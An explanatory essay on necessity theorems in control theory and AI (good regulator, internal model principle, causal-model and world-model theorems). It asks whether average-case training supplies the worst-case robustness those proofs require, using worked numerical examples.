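# Do training distributions supply the robustness and variety that necessity theorems assume?

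## What necessity theorems claim and why training matters to them

A necessity theorem is a proof that any system that performs well enough must have a certain internal structure, usually a model of its surroundings. The system may be a thermostat, a living cell, an animal or an artificial agent. The best-known early results come from cybernetics and control theory in the 1970s, and since 2024 artificial intelligence researchers have proved several new ones about learning agents. Such proofs would be useful because a large neural network's performance is easier to measure than its internal structure.

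Each theorem has a condition (how well the system must perform, and over how many cases) and a conclusion (the structure it must then have). Training produces today's AI systems by adjusting their parameters to raise their average score on sampled examples. If training never produces systems that meet a theorem's condition, the theorem can be true and still not apply to trained systems.

### Necessary and merely sufficient

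A structure is sufficient for success if a system that has it can succeed by using it, and necessary if no system succeeds without it. A street map is sufficient for walking from home to work but not necessary, since plenty of people memorise the turns. However, someone who can always give a correct route between any two addresses in town, whichever streets are closed that day, must know what the map shows in some form, because an outsider could redraw the map from their answers. Several of the modern proofs work this way, giving a procedure for reconstructing the environment from the agent's choices.

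Much of the older theory of decision-making showed only what is sufficient for acting well. For example, an agent that sees only part of its environment's state can act optimally by tracking a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that this classical result is constructive, meaning that it gives one way to succeed but leaves open whether some agent could do equally well without beliefs. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, also distinguish sufficiency from necessity, and their own theorem is a necessity result. They prove that if two hidden environments call for different actions at the same spot, an agent of any design that does nearly as well as possible in both must carry something in memory that tells them apart.

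In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove both sufficiency and necessity for one setting. Sufficiency means that one can use a roughly correct causal model of the environment (which variables influence which, and how strongly) to work out good policies for the environment after someone has altered it. The exact version of this result was already well known. Necessity, the new result, means that one can work out a roughly correct causal model from policies that stay good through a large set of alterations.

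AI researchers have long disputed whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that it does not, because the world is its own best model. The success of "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without an explicit component for predicting what will happen, has seemed to support him. Refuting Brooks would require proving that internal models are necessary, not just showing that they help. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers a necessity theorem as an answer to the question.

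### Selection theorems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed collecting such results into a single research programme. A selection theorem, in his usage, describes the kind of agent that a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. It specifies the selection process (such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition), the class of environments, and the predicted structure of the agent. Wentworth calls this structure the agent's "type signature", which covers its components, what passes between them, and how they sit in the physical system underneath.

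Wentworth suggests biology as a source of conjectures. For example, animals that never move do not usually develop brains. Here the process is evolution, the class of environments is a life spent in one place, and the predicted structure is the absence of a brain. A theorem would explain why this happens and how far the rule extends beyond animals. His main finished example is the family of coherence theorems, which show that any betting strategy that no other strategy beats in every outcome is equivalent to maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Wentworth acknowledges that these theorems fall short, since neither their assumptions nor the structure they predict quite fits real agents. They also show only that the agent bets as if it had probabilities and a utility function, not that either exists inside it.

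He also allows a selection theorem to state only a property that all optimal agents share, on the understanding that selection pushes towards the optimum. A necessity theorem on its own is of this sort. Getting from "every agent that meets condition C has structure S" to "training will produce S" requires the further, empirical premise that training produces agents that meet C. The wider the class of cases in C, the more an agent must know to handle them all, and the easier it is to prove something about its internal structure. But a wider class is also harder for any real process to cover.

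### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) is the oldest of these results with "model" in its title, and it best illustrates how a weak condition limits what a theorem can prove. Conant and Ashby wanted to change the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". They also hoped the proof would found a theoretical neurology, because if regulation requires a model, then the brain, which regulates for its owner's survival, must build one.

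Conant and Ashby's set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system being regulated, which takes each of its values at random with a fixed probability. R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. In a thermostat, S would be the outside temperature, R the heating or cooling, and Z the room temperature. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter.

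Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, works through a small case with three states, three actions and three outcomes:

| | state s1 | state s2 | state s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| action r1 | z1 | z2 | z3 |
| action r2 | z3 | z1 | z2 |
| action r3 | z2 | z1 | z1 |

Suppose the states are equally likely, and the regulator plays r2 in s2 and r3 in s3 but tosses a coin between r1 and r2 in s1. The outcome is then z1 five times in six and z3 otherwise, for an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Always playing r1 in s1 instead gives z1 every time and an entropy of zero. The proof generalises this step. If a regulator in some state mixes actions that lead to different outcomes, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common makes the distribution more uneven and so lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes outcomes within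 a state. It may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome (in s2, r2 and r3 both give z1), but Conant and Ashby set such mixing aside as unnecessary complexity. The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, which they call a model.

The theorem assumes that the regulator sees the state exactly, is strictly optimal, and is the simplest of the optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby note that other optimal regulators need not be models. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. Even with these assumptions, the conclusion is weak. If we change one entry in Harwood's table so that r3 also yields z1 in state s1, a regulator that always plays r3 without observing the state brings the entropy to zero. Its action is a constant function of the state, so it qualifies as a model of the system even though it contains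 no information about the system.

Most later writers think this undermines the claim in the title, if not the mathematics. Richens and colleagues do not count a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) raises the opposite problem, that a regulator that sees the state directly and just copies it also passes, however complicated the system. The entropy criterion also rewards consistency whether or not the outcome is desirable, as in Harwood's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.

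The internal model principle, a rigorous result from control theory related to the good regulator theorem, is less open to the charge of triviality but still faces it. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the principle, a controller that perfectly rejects a class of disturbance signals must, under suitable hypotheses, embed a dynamical copy of the system that generates them. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both the principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so permissively that the definition covers systems that don't use one.

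One response is to accept the triviality. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, assume only that an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of acceptable states. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Because the theorem assumes so little, it covers every good regulator, but the beliefs may be empty and belong partly to the observer.

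Wentworth instead strengthens the condition. His regulator receives some information early, must choose what to store, and only later learns which of many "games" it has to play. Suppose the early evidence makes rain 60% likely on one occasion and 90% likely on another. If the regulator only ever has to say whether rain is more likely than not, it can forget the difference, because the answer is the same both times. If it may also have to decide whether to accept a bet worth taking only when rain is more than 75% likely, it has to remember. Wentworth calls a set of games sufficiently rich if, for every two distinct states of belief, at least one game has different best play under each. An optimal regulator that faces a rich set and stores no more than it must has a memory equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's state. A constant policy cannot be optimal under that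 condition. The stronger result comes entirely from variety, since the 1970 theorem already required optimal performance, but only on one fixed task, which may have a trivial solution.

### Worst case and average case

Newer theorems replace the assumption of a perfect agent with a bound on regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best achievable result. Richens and Everitt measure regret as the best expected score minus the agent's. Nayebi, like Richens and colleagues, measures it as a proportion. If the best possible agent reaches a goal with probability B and the agent reaches it with probability V, the agent's regret is 1 − V/B.

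A worst-case condition requires regret to stay below a bound in every case of a stated set. An average-case condition requires only that the average regret, weighted by a probability distribution over the cases, stay below the bound.

A delivery robot has 100 errands, and the best possible robot would succeed at each one 90% of the time. The delivery robot matches that rate on 99 errands but never completes the last, which is the only one that crosses the river. Its proportional regret is 0 on 99 errands and 1 on the hundredth, so its average over equally likely errands is 0.01. With a bound of 0.05, it passes the average-case condition but fails the worst-case condition with the maximum possible regret. If the river errand comes up only once in ten thousand deliveries, the average falls to 0.0001 while the worst case stays at 1. A worst-case theorem might conclude that a competent robot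 must know where the bridge is, but that conclusion does not follow from low average regret.

Agents like this occur in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and found that every agent failed completely at some goals, even when its average regret was low.

The choice between difference and proportion matters for very difficult tasks. If an errand is added that the best robot manages only 2% of the time, a robot that never attempts it has a regret of 0.02 by difference, which is inside the bound, and of 1 by proportion. A proportional worst-case bound is therefore considerably harder to meet, because it requires competence even at nearly hopeless tasks.

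In machine learning, the weights in the average come from the training distribution, which gives the probabilities of inputs, tasks, goals and environments appearing in training. In the textbook setup, i.i.d. sampling, each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. How much we can learn about a particular case from a good average depends on coverage, meaning whether the case has a non-negligible probability in training. The river errand had a probability of one in a hundred, and later one in ten thousand, and neither was high enough to force the robot to learn the crossing.

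### What a condition ranges over

The theorems differ in which cases "every case" covers. Some cover disturbances or shifts, which change the environment but leave the objective the same. Examples are the internal model principle and Richens and Everitt's causal-model theorem, where the changes are called domain shifts. Others, such as the theorem of Richens and colleagues, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Yamin and colleagues vary both environments and goals, and require near-optimal behaviour across both at once.

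A condition may also range over the system's own parameters. Reaction rates in a cell drift with temperature, a controller's gains change as its parts age, and engineers round a neural network's weights to save memory. Requiring a system to keep working through all small changes of this sort limits how it can be built, even if its environment and goal never vary.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the training objective for a generalist agent as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over environments, tasks and chance events within each episode. Environments and tasks, two of the three kinds of variation, appear in that formula only as things to average over. The third, variation in the agent's own parameters, does not appear. The formula also gives no special weight to the worst environment or the hardest goal. Practitioners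 can change the objective, for instance by training against an adversary that looks for failures or by adding noise to the weights, and they can widen the distribution so that rare cases become common. The question is which of the theorems' conditions a process that optimises an average over sampled cases can meet, and how much of the predicted structure remains where it meets only a weaker condition.

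## Theorems that require success under every disturbance or shift

Two necessity theorems have especially strict conditions because they require a system to succeed under every change in some class. The internal model principle requires a controller's error to vanish under every disturbance of a given kind, even when the controlled equipment changes slightly. The causal-model theorem of Richens and Everitt requires an agent to make good decisions after any of a very broad class of changes to its environment. Neither proof works with only a few representative changes, so what training would have to supply depends on exactly which changes each theorem includes.

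### The internal model principle

Control engineers split a regulation problem into three parts. The plant is the system being controlled, such as a room or an aircraft. The controller acts on the plant. The exosystem generates the disturbances that the controller must cancel, or the reference signals that it must follow. It has its own dynamics (a rule that takes its present state to its next one), and the controller cannot affect it. If the disturbances are constants of unknown size, the exosystem's state never changes. If they are sine waves of one known frequency, the exosystem is an oscillator, and only the amplitude and phase are unknown. Regulation is perfect if the error, such as the gap between a room's temperature and the thermostat's setting, goes to zero over time for every signal that the exosystem can produce.

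Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved for linear systems that a controller's regulation can stay perfect under small changes in certain parameters only if the controller uses the error as feedback and the feedback path contains a copy of the exosystem's dynamics, repeated as often as the plant requires. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, called this tolerance structural stability and limited it to small perturbations "of specified types".

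The version of the theorem in *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) allows the plant's parameters to change. Four operators describe how the plant's state evolves, how the control signal enters, and how the output depends on the state and the control signal. These may change in any direction by a sufficiently small amount. The two operators through which the exosystem's signals enter may change by any bounded amount.

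The exosystem's dynamics must stay fixed. If it generates sine waves, for example, their amplitude can differ from one occasion to the next but their frequency cannot. Engineers treat an exosystem whose dynamics change as a separate problem, adaptive regulation. According to *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020), the distinction makes sense for linear systems, where a designer mainly needs to know the exosystem, but not for nonlinear ones, where the plant and exosystem jointly determine the signals that the controller must reproduce. The controller must also stay as built. Sontag writes in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that the theory perturbs the plant "but most definitely not the controller".

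### A heater with and without an integrator

Suppose a room settles at the outside temperature plus 2°C for every kilowatt of heating, and the target is 20°C. The outside temperature is constant, but the designer does not know its value in advance. One controller reads an outdoor thermometer and supplies (20 − outside temperature)/2 kilowatts. It has no memory and contains no copy of anything, yet the room settles at 20°C whatever the outside temperature. Then the heater ages and gives only 1.8°C per kilowatt. When it is 10°C outside, the controller still supplies 5 kW, and the room settles at 19°C.

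We can improve this controller by adding 5 kW for each degree of remaining error, a proportional correction. Alternatively, we can throw away the outdoor thermometer and use an integrator, which raises the power at a rate proportional to the error for as long as there is an error. The room then settles at these temperatures:

| Controller | New heater, 10°C outside | Aged heater, 10°C outside | Aged heater, 0°C outside |
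|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor thermometer only | 20°C | 19°C | 18°C |
| Thermometer and proportional correction | 20°C | 19.9°C | 19.8°C |
| Integrator | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |

The integrator stops changing only when the error is exactly zero, so it reaches 20°C with any heater that gives some positive amount of warmth per kilowatt. It is also a copy of the exosystem, because at zero error its state can stay constant at any value, just as a constant disturbance does. With the aged heater and 10°C outside, it settles at about 5.56 kW without anyone having programmed in that value.

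However, perfect regulation requires the integrator itself to be exact. If it leaks, so that its stored value decays slightly when left alone, it needs a small permanent error to hold the power up. Changing how fast it responds to the error, though, does not affect the temperature at which the room settles.

The copy also has to match the kind of disturbance. If the outside temperature falls steadily, the heating must rise steadily, but an integrator increases its output only while some error remains. In an example from a Purdue University course handout, a controller with one integrator follows a steadily rising reference signal with a permanent error of 2. Adding a second integrator gives the right copy for such signals, but in the same example it makes the control loop unstable, and the error grows without limit. Designers therefore first build the exosystem's dynamics into the controller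 and then stabilise the whole loop, as in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014).

### Why the controller must contain a copy

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version of the argument that uses only sets and functions. He assumes error feedback, meaning that nothing outside the controller influences it except through a non-zero error. Once the error stays at zero, the controller's next state therefore depends only on its present state. The exosystem is still moving, and the controller has to move with it to hold the error at zero, so the controller's own motion must reproduce the exosystem's. Wonham also assumes that different exosystem states correspond to different controller states, which makes the copy complete.

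Wonham then uses changes in parameters to derive error feedback from robustness. A controller's next state could depend directly on the state of the plant or the exosystem, as it does when the controller reads an outdoor thermometer. Wonham assumes that as the parameters vary, the plant and the exosystem pass through all their possible states, while the controller's correct next state stays the same. He calls this assumption rich parameter perturbation and describes it as crucial. It implies that the controller's next state cannot depend on the plant or the exosystem when the error is zero. The perturbations include changes to the exosystem, but only ones that move it to a neighbouring trajectory of the same dynamics.

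Some extra condition of this kind is necessary. Sontag points out that a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly but contains no model. Instead of robustness, he requires that the output respond to sudden changes in the input. He intended this condition for biology, where it is hard to check what happens under arbitrary rewiring.

How much of the exosystem a controller must copy depends on the variety of perturbations it must tolerate. The standard result is that a controller for a plant with p outputs must contain p copies of the exosystem to tolerate arbitrary small changes to the plant. A building with three separately measured zones, for example, would need three integrators. Laakkonen and Paunonen (2016) show in *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain* that a smaller model can be enough if the controller has to tolerate only a restricted class of changes.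 A designer or training process that perturbs the plant in only a few ways may therefore produce a controller with only part of the full structure.

The theorem's conclusion also depends on the error being exactly zero. In the heater example, the proportional correction leaves an error of at most 0.2°C without an integrator, and a stronger correction would leave less. Wonham notes that error feedback alone can shrink the final error, but with the drawback of requiring high gain (a very strong response to each unit of error). Suppose training penalises the squared error. With the aged heater and 0°C outside, the penalty is 4 for the thermometer alone, 0.04 with the proportional correction, and zero with the integrator. So the proportional correction achieves 99% of the improvement without the structure that the theorem predicts.

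To meet the theorem's condition through training, one would need:

- disturbances from the whole class, such as many different constant temperatures, and not just a typical one;
- plants that differ from the nominal one in every direction that the theorem allows, with a single controller responsible for all of them;
- episodes long enough for the error to settle, and a score that still separates a tiny error from none.

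If training includes both the new heater and the aged one, a controller needs memory to succeed on both, but it doesn't need an integrator. When the room is at 20°C and the outside temperature is 10°C, the controller's readings are the same with either heater, but one heater needs 5 kW and the other 5.56 kW. A controller could handle this by remembering only which of the two heaters it has, perhaps from how the room responded earlier, and looking up the power. That controller would miss by about half a degree on a heater that gives 1.9°C per kilowatt.

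### The causal-model theorem

Richens and Everitt use a causal Bayesian network as the environment, in place of the moving exosystem. The network consists of variables, a graph showing which variables directly influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some or none of these variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the variables.

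Richens and Everitt model a domain shift as an intervention on the environment's variables. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Fixing the variable at one value, adding a constant to it, and swapping yes for no are all local interventions. They use only local interventions because a more general one could give a variable new causes and create a loop in the graph, and ruling that out would require already knowing the graph. They also count masking, which withholds some of the agent's observations, as a domain shift.

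A mixture of local interventions is a random choice of one local intervention from several, with stated probabilities. For example, adding random noise to a measurement is a mixture of interventions that each add a different constant.

The agent must do well under every intervention in this class, which is enormous. A yes/no variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two), so ten such variables have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations before any mixing. Mixtures of these interventions can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables.

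Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about this setting:

1. If the agent's policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, we can work out from its policies the exact causal graph and probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility.
2. If the agent's regret, measured as a difference, is at most δ under every mixture, we can work out an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph contains no false links but may omit weak ones.
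3. The sufficiency result holds for any utility that depends on the modelled variables, and the regret of policies worked out from an approximate causal model grows in proportion to the model's error.

As Nayebi emphasises, the necessity result has a worst-case condition and concerns deterministic policies. Theorems 1 and 2 also rest on several assumptions.

The first is that the agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. Classification and forecasting usually meet this condition, because labelling a photograph, for example, does not change what is in it. Most control and reinforcement-learning tasks do not meet it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks, and Yamin and colleagues credit Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending it to sequential decisions that do affect the environment.

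Another assumption is that some change in the environment's probabilities would change the best policy. An umbrella seller who earns the same from every action has no reason to know about the weather.

The theorems also hold only for "almost all" environments. Exceptions exist, but an environment whose probabilities and utilities were drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero chance of being one. In Richens and Everitt's example, a variable X controls only how widely another variable Y scatters around zero, and the utility is the decision plus Y. Changing X changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so the best decision is the same for every X and reveals nothing about X. The "almost all" condition does not rule out environments close to such exceptions, where the decisions of an agent with some regret may reveal little about the environment.

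Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the result more general. An agent that copes without the information could also cope with it by ignoring it, so the theorem covers both kinds of agent. The assumption also affects where the model can be found, because the proof recovers the model from how the policy changes as the description of the shift changes. Yamin and colleagues remove that description, which is why their theorem is about memory. Both conclusions are about information. Richens and Everitt claim that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, which does not imply that the agent has a separate component that stores one.

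### How a switch in the decision reveals a probability

The main step of the proof is easiest to follow in a numerical example, adapted from one of Richens and Everitt's. A patient may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. A doctor must decide whether to prescribe a painkiller without being able to observe either disease. Among patients without X, prescribing is worth +3 if they have Y and −1 if they do not. Suppose a hospital cures every patient of X. We want to know p, the probability that a patient then has Y.

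Prescribing to these patients is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average. If the doctor prescribes, we learn only that p is at least one quarter. To find p exactly, we need a second intervention whose best decision is obvious from the utilities. Suppose the hospital cures patients of both diseases, so that prescribing is worth −1 and is certainly wrong.

Now mix the two interventions. With probability q the hospital cures only X, and with probability 1 − q it cures both. Prescribing is worth

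q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

on average. This is a straight line in q, and it crosses zero at q = 1/(4p). An optimal doctor who is told q will refuse to prescribe below that point and prescribe above it. If we see the switch at q = 0.625, we can conclude that p = 0.4. Richens and Everitt's algorithm locates the switch by drawing many values of q at random and counting how often each decision comes back.

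Repeating the procedure with every patient given X shows the probability of Y when X is present. If that probability differs from 0.4, X influences Y. Exchanging the roles of X and Y tests whether Y influences X. In larger networks, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards through their causes, using the probabilities it has already recovered.

An imperfect doctor may not switch decisions at exactly the optimal value of q. If we allow a regret of up to 0.1, the doctor may choose either decision whenever their values differ by at most 0.1, which happens for q between about 0.56 and 0.69. Our estimate of p could then fall anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.44.

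The informative cases are therefore those in which the two decisions are almost equally good, which are also the cases in which a mistake causes the least regret. A doctor who switches at 0.6875 instead of 0.625 has a maximum regret of 0.1, but if all values of q are equally likely, the average regret is only about 0.003. Training to minimize average regret would give the doctor little reason to correct the switching point, which contains the causal information.

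### The test on 1,000 random environments

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden yes/no variables. They chose the probabilities, utilities and direction of causation at random. For each environment they computed the optimal policy, then simulated an imperfect agent that chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. An algorithm then had to recover the probabilities and the direction of causation using only the utilities and the agent's decisions.

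The algorithm did well even with rather poor agents. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the algorithm found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Its errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with the regret bound. In a few cases, sampling error produced impossible probabilities, and Richens and Everitt substituted a random guess.

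The experiment is good evidence that the reconstruction tolerates a fair amount of regret. But its simulated agents were built to meet the regret bound under every intervention, so it doesn't show whether trained agents would meet it, which is the harder question. The experiment also has only two hidden variables, far fewer than any realistic environment.

### What training would have to contain

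To meet the condition of the causal-model theorem directly, a training set would need:

- shifts in every variable that influences the utility, including variables that the agent never observes;
- those shifts in combination, because the proof recovers each variable's probabilities under every setting of all the others, which for ten yes/no variables makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 settings;
- mixtures of shifts in many proportions, with enough of them close to the points where the best decision changes;
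- cases in which some of the agent's usual observations are missing;
- a description of each shift, or enough evidence for the agent to infer it;
- a training objective that keeps regret low in each of these cases and not just on average.

An agent could also meet the condition without training on every shift, because by Theorem 3 an accurate causal model is enough. The training data would then only have to determine the causal model, and the agent would have to learn and use it. This requires much less data than training on every shift, but more than samples from a single unshifted environment, which generally cannot determine which variable causes which. Richens and Everitt leave open whether current training methods are sufficient. They expect, but do not prove, that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts will still reveal part of the causal model.

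## Theorems that require success at every goal

The causal-model theorem varies the environment, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues keeps one environment fixed and requires an agent to do well at every goal up to some level of complexity. They prove that the agent's choices then determine, to within a stated error, the environment's transition function (the probability of each next state given the present state and action). In this section, "world model" means an approximate transition function.

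### Environments, goals and agents

The environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the exact state and picks one of at least two actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states depend only on that state and action. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. This excludes environments with irreversible mistakes, such as one where a robot can fall down a stairwell and never get out.

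The simplest goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually (with no deadline). More complex goals combine simple ones in sequence, so that the agent must achieve them in order, or in parallel, so that completing any one of several sequences is enough. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

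An agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if its proportional regret is at most δ at every goal of depth n or less. If the best possible robot gets the machine repaired or reported 70% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 63% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or about whether its preferences are rational.

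### The error bound

Theorem 1 concerns an agent with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, where n is more than 1. From the agent's choices alone, one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07, so we would know that the probability lies between 0.43 and 0.57. Reducing the error bound to 0.01 would require an agent that is just as reliable up to a depth of about 5,600.

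The failure rate matters less than one might expect, as these bounds for P = 0.5 show:

| Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 |

An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent at every goal up to depth 1,001 gives the same guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 101. For any δ below 1, the error can be as small as we like if n is large enough. But no bound follows if the agent fails completely at some of the goals that the proof relies on, because then δ = 1. The bound is also weak for rare transitions, where a small absolute error can be large relative to P.

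Like the causal-model theorem, this result is about information and doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. It establishes more than the coherence theorems, which only fit some set of probabilities to an agent's behaviour, because the probabilities recovered here are the environment's real ones. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent does well only by the standard of its own beliefs about the environment, which may be wrong. In that case, the same procedure recovers those beliefs.

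### How the first action reveals a probability

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens with probability p each time the robot pushes it. We want to find p by giving the robot goals and watching what it does. We offer it two ways to succeed:

- turn left now, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times;
- turn right now, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

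The robot cannot influence how often the door opens. It can always get back to the door, and it has no deadline, so it can be sure of completing the ten pushes. The only real decision is whether to turn left or right at the start, which commits it to "at most k" or "more than k". If p = 0.3, its chances are:

| k | Turn left (at most k openings) | Turn right (more than k openings) |
|---|---|---|
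| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot turns right for k = 1 and k = 2, and left from k = 3 onwards. The switch comes at the median number of openings, and dividing that by the 10 pushes gives an estimate of 3/10 for p. A switch at 3 shows only that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more pushes would narrow the range. We vary the threshold k until the decision flips, as we did with the mixing proportion q in the example of the doctor and the painkiller.

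A robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point. Even where the two options are closest, at 62% and 38%, the worse one succeeds only about 0.62 times as often as the better one, and δ = 0.1 requires at least 0.9 times. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so our estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

Each push uses up two sub-goals (return to the door and push it, then get the required result), and the opening turn uses one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21, and fifty pushes make one of depth 101, as in the calculation above. The bound of 0.07 is loose in the fifty-push case because the proof uses a rough inequality that covers every combination of p, n and δ. With p = 0.5 and fifty pushes, the chances of success at k = 24 are 44% for turning left and 56% for turning right, so an agent with δ = 0.1 must still turn right. It switches to left at k = 25,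 which gives an estimate of exactly 0.5.

### Agents with only immediate goals

For n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no information. Theorem 2 shows that when an agent is optimal at every goal it must achieve at the very next step, its choices put no limits on any transition probability, so a better proof could not give a bound for n = 1.

An agent can be optimal at such goals with only a table listing, for each state and each set of target states, the action most likely to land in the set. The table might show that pushing the door is at least as likely to open it as knocking, but not whether pushing works 30% or 90% of the time. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every table is optimal there, whatever the probabilities, so no table can rule out any value between 0 and 1.

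The doctor in the causal-model example also made a single immediate decision, but it revealed a probability because the hospital's interventions varied the odds. In a fixed environment, we have to vary the odds through the goal, by making it span many trials, which is why the theorem needs depth. Theorem 2 shows that agents with immediate goals can do without a world model, not that they lack one.

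### The goals that the proof needs

No training process can satisfy the condition of Theorem 1 taken literally. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (as 2 to the power of an exponential). But the proof uses very few of these goals. For each transition, it uses one either-or goal per threshold k, or about fifty goals for fifty trials. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so about 100,000 goals are enough to recover the whole transition function. The result would still hold if the agent failed at every other goal.

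Richens and colleagues think that many other small sets of goals would also work. They conclude that any agent that masters certain sets of simple tasks has, in principle, enough knowledge of the environment to do any task. They suggest this could explain why capabilities emerge that training did not target.

The theorem therefore requires only a finite list of specific goals, but ordinary tasks may not be on that list, and adding more of them may not help. Suppose we train the robot on a million household errands, some of which involve choosing between the sticky door and a longer route. Each choice shows only whether p is above or below the value at which the two routes are equally good. If the detour is roughly the same every time, the million errands test p against one threshold, while the goals in the proof test it against fifty.

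The condition on the short list is also still worst-case. Suppose p = 0.5 and the robot gives the right answer for every threshold except k = 5, where it turns left. The procedure uses the first switch it finds, so it estimates p as 5/50 = 0.1.

Richens and colleagues also suggest that similar goals could explain how animals came to have world models, since an animal that dies unless it gets an either-or navigation task right the first time would need a low failure rate. This is speculative, and few animals face choices like those in the theorem's goals, such as whether something will happen at most 24 times in 50.

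### Simpler goals, random agents and hidden states

Cifuentes reduces the set of goals further. In the theorem's formal language, a condition such as "the door opens at most 24 times in 50 pushes" must be written as a list of every acceptable order of successes and failures. The either-or goal for fifty pushes is a list of 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as "turn left, then have the door open r times in a row, or turn right, then have it stay shut s times in a row". An optimal agent turns left if pʳ is greater than (1 − p)ˢ.

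If p = 0.3, the robot prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but it prefers one success to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices place p between 0.28 and 0.32, using goals of depth 9 at most. The error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound in Theorem 1, and the number of goals needed grows only in proportion to n. For imperfect agents, the proof assumes δ is below one half. Richens and colleagues had used goals of the same form in their experiment, but without a comparable guarantee.

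These goals are simpler to state but much harder to achieve. To measure p precisely, Cifuentes sets s equal to n. With p = 0.3 and n = 50, the chance of fifty failures in a row is about one in 55 million, and near the switching point the alternative is no more likely. A proportional failure rate still requires the agent to choose correctly between these two options, but a training process that rewards success would almost never reward either one. In the counting goals of the original proof, one of the two options always has at least a 50% chance, so training on them would give frequent feedback.

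The second extension covers agents that choose at random. The method requires δ < ½ because an agent that picks left or right by coin toss succeeds half the time at every counting goal, which is always at least half the best possible rate, yet its choices carry no information about p. Cifuentes estimates p from the threshold at which the agent's more probable first action changes. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and fifty trials, the error bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

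The third extension covers agents that see only part of the environment's state, or none of it. Even an agent that cannot tell any two states apart must know the transition function, because of how the goals are defined. They have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it finds the door and pushes it, and it only needs to know p to choose the right first move. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing, and a trainer would have to see states that the agent cannot. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

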